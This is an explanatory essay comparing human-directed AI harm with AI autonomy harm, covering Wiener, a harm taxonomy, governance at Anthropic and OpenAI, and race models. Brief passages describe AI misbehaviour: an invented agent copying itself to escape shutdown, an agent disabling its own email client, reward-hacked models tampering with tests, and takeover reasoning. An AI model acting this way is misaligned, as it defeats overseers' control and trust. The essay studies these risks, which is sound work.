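# Competing interests or AI autonomy: judging which is more likely to make powerful AI harmful

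## What is being compared, and how to tell the two kinds of harm apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming, planning or reading medical scans. Companies that build the most capable systems of their time are called frontier developers. They sell to businesses, governments and the public, whose aims often conflict. Many newer systems are agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

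Powerful AI could do great harm in two ways. People could use an obedient system to hurt, cheat or rule others, or a system could pursue goals that none of the people running it want. Researchers disagree about which danger is greater, and the answer affects where money and effort for safety should go.

The two kinds of harm need different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, groups dangers partly by who has the bad intent. Against a bad user, a developer can protect the model from theft, limit access to vetted customers and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Against a bad AI system, the developer needs better supervision during training, and afterwards has to treat the system much as a security team treats an employee who might be a spy. Monitoring helps against both, but many of the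 other measures help against only one.

Work on one problem can also make the other worse. Alignment is how far an AI system's aims match those of a chosen person or group, and misalignment is the lack of such a match. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future systems that do every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They point out that a would-be dictator needs such a system to be aligned, since a misaligned one would not reliably carry out the plan. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They do not want developers to give up on alignment, and they think some forms of it need not help the dictator. They also think that preventing misuse will depend heavily on good governance.

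### The cynical view and its opposite

The cynical view is the claim that AI mainly gives people and institutions with opposing interests more power against one another, and that this is the greater danger. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Whoever pays for an AI system directs it.
2. The people and institutions that pay have conflicting interests.
3. AI increases what each of them can do to the others.
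4. AI has no ends of its own that matter as much as theirs.

If all four hold, the danger is that the buyers of AI systems will use them to harm each other and everyone else.

The cynical view's claim that people have conflicting interests needs little defence. Its claim that AI increases people's power concerns what specialists call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Uplift is hard to confine to good purposes because so much knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. The claim that those who pay for a system direct it depends on the unstated assumption that alignment mostly works, because owners can direct a system only as far as it is aligned.

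The comparison depends on the claim that AI has no ends of its own that matter as much as the competing interests of the people who use it. A reader can accept that companies and states will use AI against one another and still expect worse harm from AI pursuing its own ends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both dangers severe.

The opposing view starts from the fact that developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals by themselves. Training might leave one of these systems with goals its makers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, a claim known as the instrumental convergence thesis, so a system far more capable than people would have a reason to take control from them and the means to do it. If people lost control permanently, they could not correct the mistake.

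Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the takeover argument. Nathaniel Sharadin has argued that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. They answer that this depends on the goal. *Have fun tonight* needs few resources, but *maximize pleasure* has no limit in time or space, so more resources are always useful, and the downsides might be small for a vastly superior system. Other critics expect trained systems to act on a jumble of competing habits rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack, and that the habits training selects for their usefulness could include grabbing power. They call the takeover argument credible, but think it would take extensive empirical evidence to call it sound. That seems about right, since argument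 alone does not settle whether AI will have the relevant kind of goals.

### From Wiener to the present

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, worked on anti-aircraft fire during the Second World War and refused military work after it. He named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he saw only "a very slight hope" that the field's benefits would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power, in which a small group gains control over others that courts, voters or rivals can no longer check. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950) took this warning to the general public.

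Wiener gave his clearest statement of the cynical view in reply to a review. Writing in *Le Monde* in December 1948, a Dominican friar named Père Dubarle had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. It would collect figures on production, markets and public opinion and calculate what a population would probably do next, which would make the state the best-informed player in every game. In the revised edition of 1954, Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take over by itself. The "real danger" was that some group of people would use it to increase their control over the rest of the human race. He also thought that an army or a corporation that uses people as cogs is a machine, and is no less dangerous because it is made of people.

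His reason was that the machines of his day were too weak, not that a machine could never be dangerous on its own. A few pages later, he warned that a machine able to learn would "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have done.

By 1960 such machines existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that adjusted their play by going over past games. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, and he concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of them. He then imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its trainers could not use real wars, so they would use war games. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

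Wiener also changed his mind about Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* describes machines conquering mankind. In 1954 he told readers not to take Butler too seriously. Six years later he wrote that Butler's catastrophe would come "nearer and nearer" as machines improved. Wiener had stated both fears within a decade, mainly because machines had become better at learning in between.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) presents a current version of the cynical view, although most of the paper catalogues agents going wrong. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had email accounts, chat channels and free use of their own virtual computers. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret for someone who was not its owner.

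Yet the ethics statement at the end offers "an alternative ethical perspective", in which the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies that deliberately use AI for surveillance, control of information, automation of labour and military strength. On this view, the harm comes from systems doing what their owners want. The experiment did not measure anything that states or companies do, so this is a position and not a finding. Wiener based his position on the crudeness of the machines, while Shapira and colleagues base theirs on what is likely at present and on the incentives of the institutions in charge.

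### Three kinds of harm

Until 2019 most writers on AI policy divided the dangers into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this considers only the last step in the causal chain leading to harm, and added structure as a third category. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one well-known reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war that many of them thought they were fighting in self-defence. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so neither misuse nor accident fits.

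The comparison between people and machines needs slightly different terms:

- Human-directed harm occurs because an AI system does what its owner or user wants, whether or not that use is legal. Misuse is the part of it in which the user intends the harm, or breaks the law or the provider's rules.
- Autonomy harm occurs because an AI system pursues ends that none of the people running it want.
- Structural harm arises from competition or dependence even when AI systems obey and the people running them mean well. A race to the bottom, in which each party cuts safety because the others might, can produce it.

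Misuse alone is too narrow a category for testing the cynical view. Shah and colleagues define it as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. That definition makes sense in a developer's own safety plan, but it leaves out any harm the developer wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts companies and states as possible misusers, but only when they set out to cause harm. The cynical view is largely about owners who know about the damage and do not care, and the paper treats companies like that as an amplifier of other risks.

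"Accident", on the other hand, is too broad. It includes a self-driving car that misreads the road, even though the car has no goals of its own. Shah and colleagues distinguish plain mistakes from misalignment. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They expect ordinary testing and engineering to deal with most such errors. Mistakes support neither side of the dispute, so they are best left out of the comparison.

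Counting harms by category can give different answers for the same events, because papers classify concentration of power differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats people's use of AI surveillance and censorship to concentrate power as malicious use. Grey and Segerie classify concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can arise without anyone being to blame. It is better to ask how the power became concentrated. The harm is human-directed if a ruler used AI to escape the control of courts and voters, and structural if a market gradually moved towards a single supplier without anyone planning it.

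### Two tests for sorting a case

We can classify most cases with two tests, each of which changes one thing about the case. The obedience test is whether the harm would remain if the AI perfectly obeyed the people running it. The intentions test is whether the harm would remain if those people meant well.

"Meant well" has to be a demanding standard, or every careless company will pass. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) provides one by distinguishing direct alignment, with the operator of a system, from social alignment, with everyone the system affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. An operator who cared about those people as much as about himself would close the gap. By this standard, greed, indifference and negligence all fail the intentions test.

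Negligence needs an explicit classification because the usual terms for it are ambiguous. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter placed negligent disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them.

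The two tests give four results. The examples are invented.

| Harm remains if the AI obeys perfectly? | Harm remains if the people mean well? | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Human-directed | A lender has an agent pick out the borrowers least able to contest an unfair fee, and it picks them well. |
| No | Yes | Autonomy | A charity's fundraising agent copies itself to outside servers so that the staff cannot switch it off. |
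| No | No | Both needed | A gang sends an agent to rob one bank, and the agent goes on to shut down hospitals the gang never meant to touch. |
| Yes | Yes | Structural | Two states that want only to defend themselves hand border alerts to obedient AI for its speed, and a skirmish becomes a war overnight. |

The tests can give the wrong answer when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. For example, a dictator might order an AI system to crush the opposition when the system would have done so anyway for its own reasons. Making only the system obedient or only the dictator kind would not prevent the harm, so the tests would wrongly place the case in the structural row. Changing both at once solves this problem, because only structural harm would remain.

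The tests also don't explain why people acted as they did. They identify whose conduct could have prevented the harm, but the pressures behind that conduct need a separate inquiry. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when the chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The car ran as they had set it up, and engineers who put pedestrians' safety first would have left the brake on, so the harm counts as human-directed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would add, rightly, that other engineers under the same pressure might well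 have done the same.

### What "dominates" can mean

People who classify every case the same way can still disagree about which threat dominates, because "dominates" can mean at least four things. One threat may produce more incidents, have done more damage so far, or be more likely to end in catastrophe, for which Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population. It may also have the larger expected harm, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms.

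These measures can rank the two kinds of harm differently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that human-directed harm kills 10,000 people a year for ten years, or 100,000 in all. Autonomy harm kills nobody in an ordinary year but has a 1-in-1,000 chance, over the decade, of killing a billion people. Human-directed harm then ranks far higher on incidents and damage done, while autonomy harm ranks higher on the chance of catastrophe and on expected harm, at one million deaths (a billion divided by a thousand).

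But people can also use AI to cause catastrophes. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance that somebody uses AI to start a pandemic that kills a billion people, the expected deaths from human-directed harm rise by two million, and it leads on all four measures. The ranking by expected harm then depends almost entirely on two small probabilities that nobody can observe directly.

The period matters as much as the measure. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 3 in 100 chance over thirty years if the yearly chance stays constant, which it probably will not when the technology is changing this fast. Wiener's 1954 judgement was reasonable for the machines of that time, and he revised it within six years. Nobody can check the claim "People are the greater danger" until it specifies a period and a measure, as in "Between 2027 and 2030, human-directed harm will kill more people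 than autonomy harm." A person could accept that second claim and still expect the reverse by 2050.

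## Who pays for powerful AI and what they want from it

The cynical view assumes that whoever pays for an AI system directs it. Several groups pay, and they want different things. Investors want their shares to rise, customers want work done, and the firms that supply chips and data centres want long contracts. States also buy AI, and some invest in it. Paying may also bring only limited control. Customers who spend heavily on coding tools influence what a developer builds next, but they cannot cancel a release or fire the chief executive.

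One way to test the premise that money directs AI is to find out who can legally overrule a developer's managers, and then look at decisions where profit conflicted with the company's stated mission. If the premise is true, we would expect the company to have usually chosen profit.

### Anthropic and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both also sell computing to Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists computing deals that Anthropic cannot cancel, including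 $110 billion payable to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google, so part of what these two companies invest comes back to them as sales.

Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of it and none for more than a tenth, so no single buyer can dictate what the company does. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

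The investors have little formal power either. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, and the public shareholders can never outvote the founders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees own no stock in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust can dismiss the chief executive only through the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

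Founders can also keep control without a trust. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, another AI developer, whose own listing this year concentrated power in Elon Musk.

Formally, then, the premise fails at Anthropic, because its investors do not direct the company, but in practice its bills limit what the founders can do. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, so the coming year's commitments would use up all of it and leave nothing for salaries. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, which would carry it through a bad year or two. After that it needs much higher sales,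 because Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that nearly $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a business that capped its investors' profits. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The change removed the caps, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Microsoft could have blocked the change, but agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a $135 billion stake. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

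The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, presents this as a strength in *Built to benefit everyone*, because the foundation can spend more on causes such as curing diseases when the company does better. His argument is fair, but the stake also gives the foundation a financial interest in the growth of the company it oversees.

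Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed the conversion on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

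Those are strong powers, but they matter only if someone uses them. The conditions gave the foundation a year to find at least two directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so most of its directors can also be directors of the company they oversee. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

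OpenAI's income increasingly comes from companies, which provided more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. Total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

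### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Counsel Stack's *Delaware § 365 (Duties of directors)* (2026) gives the statute's wording, which does not specify how much weight each of the three should get.

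Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less (Justia, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, 2023). At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. People injured by an AI system may have other claims against its maker, but they cannot use this law to make the board give their interests more weight.

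Even stockholders may fail if they sue. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a case against the board of MPower Financing, a student lender, over a deal that would give control of the company to two of its creditors. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026) calls it the first written decision on what directors of a public benefit corporation owe stockholders when control changes hands. It adds that, unless directors have a conflict of interest, the law does not treat a failure to balance profit with other interests as bad faith or disloyalty. A board that gives up profit for safety therefore has good legal protection, but a board that gives up safety for profit seems to have much the same protection.

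Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the trust because its legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. OpenAI's promises to Delaware bind it more tightly than its legal form does.

### When the mission costs money

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". Karpf believes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincerely worried about AI but puts commercial ambition first, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf is also sceptical of outside evaluators working inside AI companies. In Karpf's view, evaluators whom the company's backers pay well lose their independence, while those who earn a fifth of what the staff at the next desk earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf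 proposes government regulation with real penalties, which would change what is profitable to build.

Some decisions do not fit this account. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model failed the company's safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI also delayed its stock market listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety. The delayed listing is weaker evidence than the cancelled launch, because a company whose revenue is well below plan has other reasons to wait.

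Anthropic's record is mixed. In an exchange with the critic Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including holding back a powerful model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the Pentagon. Calvin cited, among other things, Anthropic's retreat from a commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show the risks were under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that the choices Amodei listed were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

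Announcements are harder to judge than cancelled products. After the listing, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic still released the models it had ready to sell.

Companies sometimes put other concerns ahead of profit, but in the clear cases they delayed particular models by weeks or months while continuing to buy computing power for bigger ones. Karpf's claim is more accurate about the companies' general direction than about each decision.

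### What states buy and what they say they want

States are small customers of the frontier developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Military money matters far more to companies that build AI into defence and intelligence systems. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Maven uses AI to identify possible targets in images and other data. The US Army signed a separate agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

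Governments also invest. State-owned funds from Singapore and Qatar joined Anthropic's $13 billion fundraising round in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel the same year, and China set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

But governments can direct AI companies without paying them. Delaware's attorney general, for example, changed how OpenAI makes safety decisions. Governments can also ban exports, license data centres and order companies to hand over information, so the size of their contracts is a poor measure of their influence.

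Officials describe their aims more competitively than companies do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled *Winning the Race* and describes a race for "global dominance". President Trump declared at its launch that America was going to win. In 2017, China's government set a target of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That same year, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

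Two states cannot both dominate in the way that two companies can both make money, so these statements are good evidence for the cynical view's claim that the buyers of AI have conflicting interests. They are weaker evidence of what governments will do, since a politician who talks of winning may mean anything from faster growth to military superiority.

### How ordinary incentives lead to harm

Externalities can make AI harmful even if nobody wants a disaster. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $10 billion, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But a company worth $2 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 billion and the release looks worthwhile to its owners.

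Insurers normally discourage dangerous conduct by charging more for it, but this may not work for powerful AI. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Another route is the gap between what owners want and what the people working for them do, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Owners cannot watch everything, so they reward what they can measure. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales may release a product early and leave the repairs to a successor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

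AI models add another link to this chain. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they can score, and a coding model rewarded when software passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". This matters for the cynical view because if owners cannot fully direct managers, whom they can question, sue and dismiss, they should not assume that paying for a model is enough to direct it.

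### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a slower danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies invest in people largely because they need them. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools, hospitals and reliable courts, and workers who can strike or leave have some bargaining power. If AI did most of the work, the powerful would get their income from AI and lose this reason to look after everyone else.

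Drago and Laine compare states that get their income from AI to oil states. A government that gets its money from oil can neglect its people's education and still pay its army, which economists and political scientists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine accept that it has exceptions, such as Norway. They want policies that spread AI widely, build tools that make workers more useful, and strengthen democratic institutions before the income from AI arrives.

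How well the analogy works depends partly on how real the oil curse is. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that oil countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began collecting most of the profits. On that evidence, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the income and what institutions the country has when the money comes.

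Oil is profitable because it is scarce, whereas AI developers compete with one another and have to keep buying chips. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so AI does not yet produce a large surplus for a ruler to live on. Governments also still depend on workers. Income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, so a government that let wages collapse would soon run short of money unless it had found a way to tax AI.

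On the other hand, a ruler funded by oil still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can all refuse orders. AI that could replace them would remove that check on the ruler's power. The intelligence curse could therefore be worse than the oil curse, but only if AI replaces most human work and a few owners keep the proceeds. It is a reasonable warning about a possible future, though it doesn't describe 2026 well.

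The resulting harm is human-directed if rulers neglect people they no longer need, because such rulers fail the intentions test. It is structural if well-meaning governments cut spending on their people only to avoid being overtaken by rivals that spend nothing on theirs.

### The case that markets keep AI useful

Most of this commerce is ordinary trade, not a conspiracy against the public. A law firm that pays $100,000 for an AI system expects to save more than that, and the seller expects to cover its costs, so both gain. A company that sells to thousands of businesses cannot profit for long by harming them, especially when many can leave at any time. Amodei has argued that safety attracts customers for the same reason. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can understand and control.

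Self-driving cars give this argument some support. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after its fatal crash. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, about a year after one dragged a woman along a San Francisco street and California suspended Cruise's permits. Both companies had other reasons to quit, but their safety records plainly hurt them too.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and compare it to electricity and the internet. New methods have to become products, and then organisations have to change how they work to use them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes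 are dangerous. That would give companies, courts and regulators time to respond. They also think businesses will have little use for AI they cannot control, since it will make too many errors.

Companies have bought AI much faster than they have learned to profit from it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. Yet Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October that AI had so far produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside the technology industry.

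In a guide published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean small or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly escapes human control. Both sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that alignment remains unsolved. They also agreed that AI able to match people at nearly all mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, so the reassurance depends on how capable AI becomes and how fast.

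Customers can also be wrong about what they are getting. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) describes research which found that shoppers kept clicking on Amazon's top search results after the company had filled those places with advertisements. On average, the most-clicked advertised products cost 17% more and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon disputed the conclusions, saying the research overstated limited data. If the findings are right, a company can serve its customers well until they depend on it, and then serve them worse.

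Law restrains sellers, but often late. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. Customer demand for safety is also a limited restraint. Anthropic predicts in its prospectus that buyers will reward safe AI, but it also admits that revenue follows new models and that the return on safety work is unclear, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report. Neither restraint protects the people a customer means to harm, since a police state, for example, will be satisfied with surveillance software that works well.

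### What the money trail predicts

Spending is a fairly good guide to what developers will build. Anthropic told investors that knowledge work was worth more than $40 trillion in 2025, far more than any other market it mentioned. Developers that want a share of that will build agents that do longer tasks with less supervision. They will probably also fix the faults that paying customers notice, such as an agent deleting a client's files, before they deal with harm to other people.

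Knowing who pays for AI does little to predict individual decisions at companies where one person or seven people hold the votes, or what a government will do with a system after buying it. It also can't show whether a model will do what its owner wants, which matters more as customers pay for AI that works unsupervised.

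## Whether competition makes companies and states accept more danger

How carefully companies build AI depends partly on their rivals. A developer that spends three extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that slows its own companies may worry about falling behind another state.

Researchers have studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Their models show which conditions make rivals less careful, though they can't predict who will win or when. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of these models.

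### Why rivals cut precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

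A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. With an enmity of 0, it does not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 2, for example, the range of possible skill is twice the biggest lead a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

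Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth its safety level multiplied by its enmity. But the team also becomes slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With n equally placed teams it wins one time in n, so this costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

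safety = μ / (enmity × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing its own level alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, with each team trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

They also work out what happens when teams know more about capabilities. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

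| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, danger increases with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about capabilities. Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3.

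However, adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many others. It can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability rather than only their own when there is little enmity between them and skill matters little.

AI developers publish test scores with most new systems, so their situation is closer to the last column than to the first. But the model has a single finish line, whereas a company that comes second with one product usually keeps most of its customers. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the real chance of disaster. The model is more useful for identifying what increases risk-taking, which is probably higher when competitors are close, hostile and numerous.

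### When a state would choose to pause

The 2013 model does not let a disaster cost more than winning is worth. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. They consider two states that must each either race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking, or pause. Four variables affect the choice:

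- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI falls on both states, and a safe win is worth 1 on the same scale. A cost of 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about whether and how anyone can build such AI. When it is high, neither a lead nor a sprint improves a state's chances much.

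Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused to make its system safe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. They admit that such estimates are very uncertain.

Four situations can result. In *Preemption*, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In *Trust*, each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but races if it expects the other to race. In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause.

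The appendix gives formulas for how bad a catastrophe must be for each situation to arise. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is fairly low (0.1 on the model's scale), both race when the harm from uncontrolled AI is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust situation, where the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

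Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers these two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. A government therefore has a selfish reason to pause when it thinks losing control would be very harmful, losing the race would be bearable, or the finish line may not exist.

States act on what they believe about these dangers, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried. They cite open letters from scientists, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the safety institutes several governments then set up, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily. Public concern is easier to show. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, cites a Pew poll from February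 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

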